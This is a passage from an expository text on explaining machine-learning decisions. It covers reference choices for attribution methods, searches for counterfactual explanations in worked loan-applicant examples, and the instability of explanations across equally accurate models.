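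Sun, Wang and Rudin define the *sparse explanation value* as the smallest number of features that must change to the reference's values to change the decision. A low value means a short explanation, but a distant reference makes a low value easier to get. If the reference is the typical approved applicant, who earns 80 and owes 15, changing our applicant's income to 80 is enough for approval, so the value is 1. A much closer reference earns 56 and owes 7, for a score of 2. Changing only her income to 56 gives her a score of −4, and so does changing only her debt to 7, so she needs both changes and the value is 2.

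A short explanation can also be absurd. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a 21-year-old would get a loan with a credit history of 15 years instead of 3, which would mean the history began at age 6. They suggest placing several references among different groups of approved people and using the nearest one, or moving a reference slightly to shorten the explanation. For one borrower in a data set from the credit-scoring company FICO, the mean reference and the nearest group's reference each changed three features, while a slightly moved reference changed two. There isn't always a trade-off between closeness and brevity, because on some data sets the nearest-group references were closer and also needed fewer changes on average. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that none of these versions accounts for causal links between features.

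### How to fill in missing features

Shapley values with a reference population need one more choice. To calculate v(S), the score when only the features in S are known, a program must fill in the other features with values from the population. With *independent* filling-in, it takes those values from any random person. With *conditional* filling-in, it takes them only from people who share the applicant's known values:

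v(S) = E[ f(x for S, r for the rest) ]  (independent)

v(S) = E[ f(r), given that r equals x on S ]  (conditional)

The two rules can disagree about whether a feature matters at all. Imagine a lender whose score is simply the applicant's income. The files also record whether people own their home, but the formula ignores this. There are eight people in the population:

| | Earn 120 | Earn 30 | Average income |
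|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 3 | 1 | 97.5 |
| Renters | 1 | 3 | 52.5 |
| Everyone | 4 | 4 | 75 |

An owner who earns 120 scores 45 above the average. When features are filled in independently, home ownership gets 0 and income gets the whole 45, because switching someone from renter to owner never changes the score.

With conditional filling-in, each feature's contribution depends on the order in which the features are revealed. If home ownership comes first, learning that she is an owner raises her expected score by 22.5, from 75 to 97.5, and her income adds the other 22.5. If income comes first, it adds all 45 and home ownership adds 0. The average over both orders is 11.25 for home ownership and 33.75 for income. An owner who earns only 30 also gets +11.25 for home ownership, but −56.25 for income.

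*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that in any formula that adds up weighted features, a feature with a weight of 0 always gets an attribution of 0 under independent filling-in. Under conditional filling-in, this holds only if the feature is independent of the others. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent filling-in for almost all cases, because conditioning confuses association with causation. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that independent filling-in is causal in the sense that it describes the effect of changing the numbers that enter the computer, not the effect of changing a person's life.

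The main argument for conditioning is that filling in features independently can create impossible people, such as a 21-year-old with a 50-year-old's credit history. The model's score for such a person means little because the training data contained nobody like that. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland therefore favour conditioning for risk management, since strongly correlated features can otherwise get implausibly large attributions.

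The 11.25 is also useful. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which mainly uses conditional values, cites the view that they measure the model's dependence on the information a feature carries. In the example, home ownership carries information about the score because owners tend to earn more, so someone who knows only that a person owns a home can make a better guess at that person's score.

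An applicant who wants to know what the lender's formula did with her file should get independent values. If she gets conditional values, she may think that owning a home earned her 11.25 points, when she would lose none by selling it. Conditional values are more useful to an investigator who suspects that a lender favours men through a formula that doesn't include sex, because independent values give sex 0 even if the formula relies on a close substitute for it. But the conditional value can't show whether the lender had a legitimate reason to use that substitute. Some researchers have proposed compromises, such as restricting independent filling-in to realistic combinations. Others calculate causal Shapley values, which require a diagram of how the features cause one another, as *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes.

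### Tests on medical images

Geiger and colleagues compared references on three kinds of medical image: manometry recordings, chest X-rays and brain scans. They kept the classifier and Integrated Gradients the same and changed only the reference. Two generative models produced the counterfactuals. A variational autoencoder compresses the image into a short code, shifts the code towards the healthy class and turns it back into an image. A diffusion model adds noise to the image and then removes it while steering the result towards a healthy image.

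Specialists outlined the diseased region in each test image. The table gives the percentage of total attribution that fell outside the outline, so lower is better.

| Reference | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 85 | 92 | 65 |
| Blurred copy | 89 | 87 | 81 |
| Random noise | 92 | 94 | 82 |
| 50 random training images | 83 | 92 | 75 |
| 50 random healthy images | 82 | 92 | 74 |
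| Counterfactual (autoencoder) | 72 | 88 | 61 |
| Counterfactual (diffusion) | 75 | 85 | 60 |

The counterfactuals did best overall, although a blurred copy was about as good for chest X-rays. On the brain scans, averaging over 50 training images did worse than using an all-zero reference, and limiting the population to healthy people hardly helped. Even with the best references, most of the attribution fell outside the outline. Subtracting the counterfactual from the scan did worse still, with 87 to 97 per cent outside, so Integrated Gradients improves on a direct comparison of the two images.

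Geiger and colleagues measured overlap with the outlines instead of using ablation tests, which replace the highest-ranked pixels and record how far the score falls. They set ablation tests aside because, when they took the attributions from the zeros reference and deleted everything outside the outline, the resulting map did not do well on these tests on any of the three data sets. The replaced pixels may have disturbed the network, or the network may use information outside the outline, and this check can't distinguish the two. If the network does use such information, an explanation that stays inside the outline will look right to a doctor but be wrong about the network. The results are therefore better evidence that counterfactual references help locate the disease than that they show how the network detected it.

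Vu and colleagues worked with classifiers that process microscope slides of tissue as many small patches. To explain why a classifier found a tumour, they took the reference patches from 30 slides of the opposite class. Their method, Contrastive Integrated Gradients, follows the line from reference to input but measures the squared distance between the classifier's outputs at each point and its outputs for the reference. The attributions add up to a squared distance, so their total is the same whether the tumour score rose or fell.

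On slides of breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, the new method scored 0.950 with one classifier, compared with 0.891 for ordinary Integrated Gradients (higher is better). With a simpler classifier, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.965 and 0.962. The gap was larger on one type of lung cancer, at 0.603 against 0.396. On another type, with the simpler classifier, a rival method scored 0.302 and the new method 0.281.

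These results are weak evidence about the choice of reference, because every version of Integrated Gradients in the experiment used the same one. The plain gradient, which uses no reference, scored 0.893 on the breast cancer slides and did as well as ordinary Integrated Gradients. Vu and colleagues also designed the measure. It starts with patches from the opposite class and replaces them with the highest-ranked patches of the explained slide, so the test relies on the same contrast between classes as the reference does. They argue for an opposite-class reference on the grounds that it avoids the faults of zeros and averages, but they did not test it against those alternatives.

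### Matching the reference to the question

Choosing a reference is easier when the user starts from the question the explanation should answer. The table lists the references that suit common questions and what can go wrong with each reference.

| Question | Reference | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Why does this input score differently from a blank one? | Zeros or black | Zero may itself be evidence |
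| How does it differ from a typical input? | Mean input | No such case may exist |
| Which fine details mattered? | Blurred copy | Large features survive the blur |
| Why this case rather than that one? | A real case with the other decision | Irrelevant differences get credit |
| Why did it fall short of the threshold? | A point on the boundary, or real cases near it | Different boundary points divide the gap differently |
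| What in this case made the difference? | A counterfactual of the same input | The generator may change the wrong things |
| Why is the score above or below average? | The whole population | Opposite contributions cancel |
| Why is the score not an ordinary one? | Real cases that score near the average | There may be too few of them |
| What is the shortest list of changes that reverses the decision? | A typical case with the other decision | The changes may be large or impossible |

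## Searching for a counterfactual

A program has to search for a counterfactual for each input, whereas a reference such as an all-black image or an average applicant exists before anyone asks for an explanation. Infinitely many counterfactuals may qualify, and the usual rule is to take the one closest to the input, as in Lewis's account of possible worlds. Someone has to define "closest", and that choice can determine which changes a person is advised to make. The search may also take too long to finish.

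### The objective

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, turned the rule into an objective, a quantity for a program to minimise. They were writing about European data protection law and wanted explanations that people could use without understanding how a model works inside. For an input x and a desired score y′, their program looks for the changed input x′ that solves

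min over x′, max over λ:  λ × ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

The difference f(x′) − y′ is how far the changed input's score is from the desired score. Squaring it penalises both overshooting and undershooting. The distance d(x, x′) measures how much the input has changed. The positive number λ sets the weight given to missing the target relative to moving further from x. In practice, the program minimises the sum for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the miss is small enough.

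The method uses the same techniques as training, except that the program adjusts the input instead of the model's weights, which stay fixed. Software that can train a model can therefore usually run the search as well.

Increasing λ brings the counterfactual's score closer to the target, but the score can still fall short. Suppose our applicant, who earns 50, owes 10 and scores −10, can change only her income. Let the target score be 0 and the distance be the rise in income divided by 20. For a rise of u, the objective is λ(u − 10)² + u/20, which is smallest at u = 10 − 1/(40λ). With λ = 0.01, the recommended rise is 7.5, which leaves her score at −2.5. With λ = 1, it is 9.975, which leaves her score at −0.025. The lender would refuse her in both cases. The recommended rise stays below 10 however large λ becomes, because the squared penalty almost vanishes near the target while each extra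 unit of income still adds 1/20 to the distance.

A program can avoid this by aiming slightly past the threshold and checking the result. *DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) compared a dozen search methods and required every counterfactual to clear the threshold by 0.0001. A result is *valid* if it gets the desired decision and obeys all the stated restrictions, and a method's *validity* is the share of cases in which it returns a valid result.

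### How the distance measure picks the advice

The applicant needs 10 more points. Each unit of income adds 1 point and each unit of debt she pays off adds 2, so raising her income by u and reducing her debt by v takes her exactly to the threshold when u + 2v = 10. The best pair of changes depends on the distance measure.

Euclidean (straight-line) distance is smallest when u² + v² is smallest. Replacing u with 10 − 2v gives 100 − 40v + 5v², which has its minimum at v = 4. Then u = 2, so in the nearest counterfactual she earns 52 and owes 6.

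Absolute distance adds the two changes. Here u + v equals 10 − v, which falls until v reaches 5, where no rise in income is needed. The closest counterfactual therefore keeps her income the same and reduces her debt to 5.

However, a unit of debt may be harder to change than a unit of income. Suppose incomes typically differ by 20 among applicants and debts by 4. Dividing each change by its feature's typical spread and adding the results gives u/20 + v/4, which equals 0.5 + 0.15v. This is smallest when v = 0, so the nearest counterfactual leaves her debt unchanged and sets her income to 60.

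| Distance | What the program minimises | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | u² + v² | 52 | 6 |
| Absolute | u + v | 50 | 5 |
| Absolute, divided by spread | u/20 + v/4 | 60 | 10 |
| Largest single change | the larger of u and v | 53.3 | 6.7 |

All four applications score 0, apart from rounding, and each is the closest by a different measure. The choice of measure therefore determines whether the applicant is told about her income, her debt or both.

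Absolute distance led to a single change both times because it grows by the same amount with each unit of change in a feature, so the program puts the whole change into the feature that raises the score most per unit of distance. With Euclidean distance, each further unit of change in the same feature adds more distance than the last, which encourages many small changes. Wachter and colleagues prefer absolute distance because people can understand and use a short list of changes more easily.

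They also recommend dividing each change by the feature's *median absolute deviation*, which is the median distance of the feature's values in the data from their median. A few extreme values can inflate the standard deviation but hardly affect this measure.

Wachter and colleagues tested several distances on a small neural network that predicts the first-year grades of American law students from race, earlier grade average and score on the law school entrance test. They asked what would have to change for each student to get a predicted score of 0, which is the average. The table gives the results for three students.

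| Student and predicted score | Actual values | Plain Euclidean distance | Weighted absolute distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, 0.54 | Grades 3.7, test 48.0 | Grades −1.6, test 45.9 | Grades 3.7, test 32.4 |
| White, −0.57 | Grades 2.7, test 18.3 | Grades 8.4, test 20.6 | Grades 2.7, test 34.9 |
| Black, −0.77 | Grades 3.3, test 28.0 | Grades 5.3, test 28.9, white | Grades 3.3, test 33.5, white |

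Plain Euclidean distance counts a one-point change in grade average the same as a one-point change in test score, although grades vary over a much smaller range. The program therefore recommended impossible grades, including a negative one. With weighted absolute distance, it left the grades unchanged.

The data record race as 0 or 1, but an unrestricted search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search twice, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and kept the result closer to the original input. For both black students in their sample, the counterfactual changed their race to white, which shows that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals left race unchanged, but race may still have affected their predictions, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the features on which a decision depends.

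### Restrictions on the search

An applicant can't act on a counterfactual that makes her younger. Most programs therefore minimise the distance subject to conditions:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 0 and x′ in A(x)

The set A(x) contains the changed inputs permitted for this person. For one set of consumer credit records, Pal and colleagues fixed age, number of dependants and past late payments. Income could only rise, and the debt ratio could only fall. For categorical features such as job type, the program had to pick one existing category instead of a fraction of each.

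Limiting which changes are allowed can alter which counterfactual is closest. With Euclidean distance, the closest option is for the applicant to earn 52 and owe 6, but if she may change only one feature, it is to owe 5. In *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization*, Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020) present a method that limits how many features may change and also chooses the order of the changes, because one change may cause another. In their artificial loan data, each step up in job skill raises income by 6. A method that ignores this advises a person to raise their income by 5. Theirs advises them to improve their job skill by 1 and then raise their income by 6, which looks like more work but only requires the first step, because that step causes the second. The advice depends on the accuracy of the estimated causal effects, which the method assumes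 are linear.

Restrictions can also rule out every counterfactual. An applicant who earns 30 and owes 10 scores −30. If her income is fixed, paying off the whole debt raises her score only to −10, so no counterfactual exists. When a program finds no counterfactual, it is usually unclear whether none exists or the search missed one. Pal and colleagues used a solver that can prove that no permitted counterfactual exists, and it did so for four of their 3,000 combinations of a person and a model.

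Plausibility is the hardest restriction to specify. Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues (2024) point out in *CF-OPT* that researchers haven't agreed on a definition. Common substitutes include closeness to real cases, a high density of data around the counterfactual, and whether a generative model can produce it.

### Why the closest counterfactual is hard to find

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how much computation it takes to decide whether changing at most k features can reverse a model's decision, in the simple case where every feature is either 0 or 1. The amount depends on the kind of model.

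A decision tree tests one feature of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the decision. A program can find the fewest changes that would reverse the decision by working backwards from the leaves. It assigns 0 to each leaf with the opposite decision and infinity to each leaf with the current one. At each test, it compares the number from the branch that the input follows with 1 plus the number from the other branch, and keeps the smaller. The number at the top of the tree is the fewest changes needed. One pass through the tree is enough, provided that no path tests the same feature twice.

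A *perceptron* adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, like the lender's formula. The program ranks the features by how far changing each one would push the total towards the other decision, changes the top k, and checks whether the decision reverses. If it doesn't, no other set of k changes will reverse it. This also takes time proportional to the size of the model.

For networks with intermediate layers, however, the problem is *NP-complete*. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but a method that always found one quickly would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists.

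The proof turns one of those famous problems into a question about a network. In the vertex cover problem, we have a set of points with lines between some of them, and we want to pick at most k points so that every line has a picked point at one end or the other. Barceló and colleagues build a network that has one input per point and answers yes exactly when the inputs set to 1 touch every line. A simplified version needs just one layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For a line between points u and v, the unit

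max(0, 1 − u − v)

outputs 1 if neither point is picked and 0 if at least one is. The network adds up these outputs and answers yes only if the sum is 0.

When no point is picked, the network outputs no as long as there is at least one line. Changing this to a yes with the fewest changes means picking the fewest points that touch every line. For three points joined in a triangle, picking one point always leaves the opposite line untouched, so the closest counterfactual has two points picked. Trying every combination is easy with three points, but with 100 points there are about 10³⁰ combinations. If a program could always find the closest counterfactual quickly, it could also solve the vertex cover problem quickly.

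Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that the result concerns the worst case, and the problem may be easier for networks trained on loan records than for networks designed to be difficult. They also prove that the problem is harder for some deep networks than for shallow ones, for example with 36 layers rather than 6. This proof assumes that a widely used kind of conjecture holds and that the weights have few digits.

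The on-off behaviour of the units makes the practical difficulty visible. Someone who wants the exact answer can describe the whole network to a *mixed-integer solver*, a program that minimises a quantity subject to linear conditions when some variables must be whole numbers. Let a be the total that enters one ReLU unit and z its output. Suppose that a always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. With a variable s that must be 0 or 1, four conditions describe the unit:

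z ≥ 0
z ≥ a
z ≤ U × s
z ≤ a − L × (1 − s)

If s = 1, the unit is on and the last condition becomes z ≤ a. Since z ≥ a as well, z must equal a. If s = 0, the unit is off and the third condition becomes z ≤ 0, so z = 0. This is possible only when a isn't positive, because z ≥ a. For example, if a = 3, setting s to 0 would require z to be both at most 0 and at least 3, so the solver has to set s to 1 and z to 3.

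Each unit adds a variable like s, and 50 units allow 2⁵⁰ on-off patterns, about 10¹⁵. For any one pattern, the network is a linear formula, so it is easy to find the closest counterfactual within that pattern. The solver must also show that no other pattern contains a closer one. Many patterns can't occur, and the solver can discard large groups at once, but the number of patterns still doubles with every unit. Pal and colleagues ran exact solvers on networks with 64 units in each layer.

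### Gradient descent and its starting points

Wachter and colleagues use gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that reduces the objective fastest. This can fail on a model whose score rises and falls several times. Suppose a neural network replaces the lender's formula and the applicant's debt stays at 10. The table gives the network's score at several incomes, and the score changes linearly between them.

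| Income | 40 | 44 | 48 | 50 | 54 | 58 | 66 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −6 | 2 | −14 | −10 | −2 | −8 | 0 | 4 |

With a large λ, a search that starts from the applicant's actual income of 50 climbs to 54 and stops, because the score falls on both sides. The network still refuses the application there, with a score of −2. A search that starts from 60 climbs to 66, where the network approves. A search that starts from 46 moves down, because the score rises as income falls, and stops at 44.5, where the network also approves. Depending on the starting point, the applicant gets no advice, advice to earn 16 more, or advice to earn 5.5 less.

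Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternatives for the person. More starting points make success more likely but can't guarantee it.

Gradient descent's failure rate varies widely. *IMFACT* (2026) tested the method on two collections of time series, and it found a valid counterfactual in 58 per cent of cases on one and 30 per cent on the other. Two rival methods, including the one the paper introduces, succeeded every time on both. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026), gradient descent often failed on a data set called Power, and the paper suggests the cause was the same kind of trap as the peak at 54. But most methods in the *CEL* (2026) benchmark reached perfect validity on every data set. Failure therefore depends on the model, data set and settings as well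 as the method, so a good record on one lender's model is weak evidence that a method will work on another's.

### Exact solvers, regions and real cases

An exact solver avoids the problem of starting points. If it finishes, it returns the closest counterfactual or proves that none exists. It needs every weight in the model, which a lender has but an applicant usually doesn't. Pal and colleagues gave exact solvers 60 seconds per case on networks of two, four and eight layers. The solvers proved that a result was the closest in 3,448 of 5,400 cases, or 64 per cent. The few cases they solved on the eight-layer networks were easy ones. A solver may find a good counterfactual early and spend the rest of its time ruling out closer ones.

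For some models, a program can do most of the computation in advance. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) does this for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. It processes a forest once to make later searches faster, and it still guarantees the closest counterfactual.

*Region-by-region search* uses the fact that a complicated model may be simple within a small region. *DCFO* (Amico, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to explain why a program marked a data point as an outlier. The program scores a point by comparing how densely other points surround it with how densely they surround its neighbours. A score of about 1 is ordinary, and a common threshold for an outlier is 1.5. When the point moves, its set of neighbours can change suddenly and make the score jump, so ordinary gradient descent fails.

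The method divides the space into regions in which the neighbours, and the neighbours' neighbours, stay the same. Inside a region the score changes smoothly, so gradient descent works. The program returns the solution if it falls inside the region whose formula produced it, and otherwise starts again from that point with the new region's formula. In one two-dimensional example, a point scores 1.89 and needs a score of 1.10. The first solution lies in another region, where its actual score is 1.11, and a second search from there reaches 1.10.

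The method of Amico and colleagues had an average validity of 1.00 on 50 data sets. Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical estimate of where good candidates are likely to be, reached 0.84. A *genetic search*, which keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones, reached 0.38. Both of these general methods can work from the model's scores alone. Moving each outlier onto the nearest ordinary point worked only 88% of the time, because the score depends on the neighbours' density as well as the point's own position. When Amico and colleagues held a random selection of features fixed, the validity of their method fell to 0.87 and that of Bayesian optimisation to 0.73. They designed their method for this one kind of outlier detection, so its lead over general methods isn't surprising and may not carry over to loan decisions.

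Another approach, FACE, links similar training cases and follows the links from the input to cases with the desired decision. Kanamori and colleagues describe the result as a sequence of real instances, which for our applicant might be several people with gradually better finances. The last instance exists in the data, so it is plausible, but an invented one might be closer to the input. When Amico and colleagues tried FACE on outliers, it found no valid counterfactuals.

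| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Scores and gradients | Nothing until someone checks the result | Usually low, but rises with each restart |
| Exact solver | All of the model's weights or rules | The closest counterfactual, or proof that none exists, if it finishes | Can exceed any practical time limit |
| Region-by-region search | A formula for the score in each region | A result that passes a check, though perhaps not the closest | Grows with the number of regions it visits |
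| Genetic search | Scores only | Nothing until someone checks the result | Many evaluations of the model |
| Path through the data | Decisions and training cases | An end point that is a real case | Building and searching a network of cases |

### What a large comparison found

Pal and colleagues combined several of these ideas in DASH, a method that keeps up to 16 refused candidates at a time. For each candidate, it tries changing single features and uses the gradient to estimate where the decision boundary lies. It then keeps the candidates that seem likely to lead to the shortest total distance, and repeats the process for up to ten rounds. Every candidate must satisfy the restrictions from the start. Once DASH finds a valid counterfactual, it tries to move that counterfactual back towards the original input without losing the desired decision.

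In the lender's example, the program computes the estimate from the applicant's 10-point shortfall and the formula's gradient, which is 1 for income and −2 for debt. For Euclidean distance, it divides the shortfall by the length of the gradient, √(1² + 2²), and gets about 4.5, which is the distance from (50, 10) to (52, 6). For absolute distance, it divides by the size of the largest gradient, 2, and gets 5. For the largest single change, it divides by the sum of the gradients' sizes, 3, and gets about 3.3. These estimates are exact because the formula is linear everywhere. In a ReLU network, they are exact only while the on-off pattern stays the same.

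The comparison covered 9,000 cases from four data sets on credit, income and reoffending, with networks of 2 to 32 layers. In 94.6 per cent of cases, DASH returned a valid counterfactual that was at most 5 per cent further away than the best one any fast method found. Its median search took 0.061 seconds. The runner-up, a method adapted from attacks on image classifiers, met the same standard in 41.1 per cent of cases and took 0.298 seconds. It returned a valid counterfactual in 93.6 per cent of cases, but usually one further away than necessary.

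DASH came within 1 per cent of the closest counterfactual's distance in 82.7 per cent of the 3,448 cases where an exact solver had proved which counterfactual was closest. This is the strongest evidence for the method, because the comparison doesn't depend on how well other methods did. But these cases come only from the shallower networks, and mostly from those that exact solvers can handle.

Pal and colleagues were testing their own method and wrote their own versions of all the others. Two of those, FAB and DeepFool, ran without the restrictions on what a person can change, and most of their results violated those restrictions. The methods ranked differently on other data. On images of handwritten digits, where every pixel could change freely, FAB met the 5 per cent standard in 97 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the distance measure, and DASH in 45 to 61 per cent. On records of gene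 activity in blood cells, the runner-up from the credit and income data succeeded every time with two of the three distance measures and beat DASH. A method that works well on loan applications may therefore be a poor choice for images, and vice versa.

### Changes that nobody can see

FAB and DeepFool were built to fool image classifiers by finding an *adversarial perturbation*, a change to an image that is too small for people to notice but makes the network assign a different label. Wachter and colleagues point out that the smallest such change is a counterfactual, so the same search finds both.

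Images are vulnerable because they have many features. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the score's gradient has magnitude 0.1 for each pixel. Changing every pixel by 0.001 in the right direction moves the score by 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1. That may be enough to change the label, even though nobody could see the difference.

Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues found the same problem in a system that reads a map from the computer game Warcraft. A neural network estimates how hard each part of the map is to cross, and a solver then finds the easiest route. They searched for a similar map on which a different route would be best. A direct search over the pixels returned a map whose changes were visible only when magnified ten times, so it doesn't help a person understand why the system preferred the original route.

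The adversarial map is still a correct answer to the question the program was given, because the system does choose another route for it. It would also be useful to an engineer who wants to know how fragile the system is. But it fails as an explanation because the change doesn't correspond to anything meaningful to a person looking at the map, such as the absence of a forest.

To get meaningful changes, Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues search through the short codes from which a variational autoencoder builds maps, instead of through pixels. Any code tends to produce something that resembles a map, but unusual codes can still produce bad maps, so the method penalizes them. The autoencoder is trained so that the codes of real maps roughly follow a bell curve in every dimension. In n dimensions, nearly all such codes lie about √n from the centre, or about 10 if the code has 100 numbers. The penalty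 grows as a code's distance from the centre moves away from √n.

The program now depends on a second model, the autoencoder. If the autoencoder reproduces a map inaccurately, the estimated costs change before the search begins, and the explanation may include that error. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues reduce the problem by training the autoencoder to preserve the estimated costs as well as the picture, but they can't remove it entirely.

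### Counterfactuals cut off from real cases

A counterfactual can be visible and easy to describe but still rest on an accident of training. In the table of incomes, the network approves a narrow band from 43 to 44.5, then refuses every higher income up to 66. If the lender has never approved a real applicant with a similar income and debt, the band probably reflects a quirk of the network rather than anything it learned about borrowers.

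An exact solver would nevertheless return an income of 44.5, because that is the closest income the network approves. Gradient descent from 50 would miss it, and a method that searches only near real approved applicants might miss it too. When the objective measures only distance, a better search can therefore produce a worse explanation.

One check is to look for a path that connects the counterfactual to a real approved applicant without passing through a refusal. With her debt held at 10, no such path leads from an income of 44.5 to an applicant who earns 70, because the network refuses everyone between 44.5 and 66, but one does lead there from 66. Requiring such a path, or allowing income only to rise, would rule out the narrow band, but the closest remaining counterfactual would be 16 away instead of 5.5.

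A program can also require the counterfactual to pass the decision threshold by some margin. Amico and colleagues suggest requiring an outlier score of at most 1.25 when the threshold is 1.5, which pushes the counterfactual into a denser part of the data. For a lender, a similar margin could require a score of 3, which no income between 43 and 44.5 reaches. Methods without any such requirement seem to produce less plausible counterfactuals. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, the methods that aimed for plausibility achieved it on both data sets, while gradient descent and the others that didn't aim for it gave less plausible results.

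The applicant can't make these checks herself because they require the model and the training data. She sees only the advice, which accurately describes an application the lender's model would approve. A lender could even deliberately train a model so that a standard search returns misleading counterfactuals.

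## Choosing among many valid counterfactuals

Suppose a lender asks 20 yes-or-no questions, gives every answer the same weight and approves anyone with at least five yeses. An applicant has answered no to all 20. A perfect search for the smallest change that gets her approved would find 15,504 sets of five answers (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16, divided by 120). All are valid counterfactuals and equally close to her application, but each would mean different advice for her.

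*Multiplicity* means that several explanations of one decision all meet the stated requirements. Researchers often call it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Artelt, Schulz and Hammer (2022) point out in *Why Here and Not There?* that most methods for generating counterfactuals ignore the problem.

This gives whoever runs the program a lot of choice over which explanation to give. Each question appears in 3,876 of the sets, a quarter of the total, so a lender that would rather not mention one question still has 11,628 equally short explanations to choose from. If the applicant can't change five of her answers, such as the one about her age, only 3,003 of the sets are useful to her.

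### Different programs, same model

The 15,504 sets tie because the questions have equal weight. Even without ties, two programs can return different counterfactuals for the same model if they use different distance measures or starting points, as happened with the loan applicant.

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) use a model small enough to print in full. It decides where to take a friend based on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity.

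| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

On a hot day, the model assigns a climber to the beach. A program that changes as few features as possible returns two counterfactuals, a mild day and a freezing one, while one that treats mild as closer to hot than freezing is returns only the mild day.

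Anyone with access to the model can verify that both answers are valid, so a better search wouldn't remove the disagreement. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), cited in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), write about such disagreement and warn in their subtitle that transparency can be misleading. An applicant who receives one counterfactual can't tell that another program would have named a different feature. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that lenders should at least disclose how they generate their explanations.

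### Equally accurate models

Lenders also retrain and replace their models. Suppose our lender switches from income − 2 × debt − 40 to

f = 2 × income − debt − 100

and that both formulas predict repayment equally well. The applicant scores −10 with either one. The old formula would have approved her with a debt of 5. If she pays off half her debt and returns after the switch, she scores 100 − 5 − 100 = −5, and the lender refuses her again.

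In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022), Brunet, Anderson and Zemel measured how much explanations vary between models of similar accuracy. They trained 1,224 models on each of three data sets about credit and car insurance, and kept the 36 that best ranked people by risk, which included various designs. Separately, they trained the best design 100 times, changing only the random numbers used in training.

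They then calculated Shapley values for 1,000 people, using the average applicant as the reference. The table shows the percentage chance that two models of similar accuracy give different results for the same person.

| Data set | Training | Top three attributions differ | One of the top five changes sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Same design | 72.1 | 20.1 |
| Credit card | Various designs | 83.5 | 62.7 |
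| Consumer credit | Same design | 54.1 | 13.5 |
| Consumer credit | Various designs | 66.9 | 19.5 |
| Car insurance | Same design | 48.1 | 2.5 |
| Car insurance | Various designs | 78.4 | 34.2 |

A change of sign is the more serious problem. A person's existing credit lines might count against her in one model and in her favour in another, equally good one. The decisions varied much less. When the models accepted half of all applicants, two of them gave different decisions for about 4 to 13 per cent of people.

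A lender can't spot the unstable explanations by looking for uncertain predictions. On the credit card and insurance data, models' disagreement about a person's risk had almost no correlation with their disagreement about the explanation. Two models can give the same score for an input and still have gradients that point in different directions there.

These figures all concern attributions, and for counterfactuals Brunet and colleagues give only a small demonstration on artificial data with two features. They trained 200 networks that differed only in their random seed and kept the best 3 per cent, whose accuracy ranged from 93.3 to 93.6 per cent. The position of the nearest decision boundary sometimes varied considerably between these networks.

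Bensmail (2026), in *EvoXplain*, looked for a pattern in the variation by training a network 200 times on each of five splits of an income data set. Accuracy stayed at about 85 per cent, but in every split the attributions fell into two groups. On a breast cancer data set they formed a single group, so retraining doesn't always produce competing explanations. The two groups on the income data are weak evidence of two different ways of reasoning, because they may be close together. The reported similarities lie between 0.90 and 1.00, where 1 means that two sets of attributions have the same proportions. The analysis also averages over many cases near the decision boundary, so it doesn't measure what any one person would be told.

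Brunet and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate explanation *should* change when the model does. But the applicant needs some assurance that the advice will still hold after she follows it. Barocas and colleagues describe a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. If the applicant reduces her debt to 5, as advised, the lender would have to approve her even though she wouldn't qualify under its new formula.

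### Why similar people can get opposite advice

Two people with nearly identical applications can receive very different advice from the same model. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that this is unavoidable for some models. *Recourse* is a change that a person can make to get a different decision. No attribution method can always point towards recourse and also vary continuously with the input, that is, without jumping when the input changes slightly.

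An example with one feature is enough to show why. Let the score be f(x) = x², and suppose each person needs to raise the score by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2. The explanation is a single number, a(x). A positive value is a recommendation to raise x, and a negative value is a recommendation to lower it.

Raising x by the full 2 changes the score by

(x + 2)² − x² = 4x + 4

which is at least 1 when x ≥ −0.75. Lowering x by 2 changes the score by

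(x − 2)² − x² = 4 − 4x

which is at least 1 when x ≤ 0.75. Shorter moves don't help anyone whom the full move in the same direction can't help.

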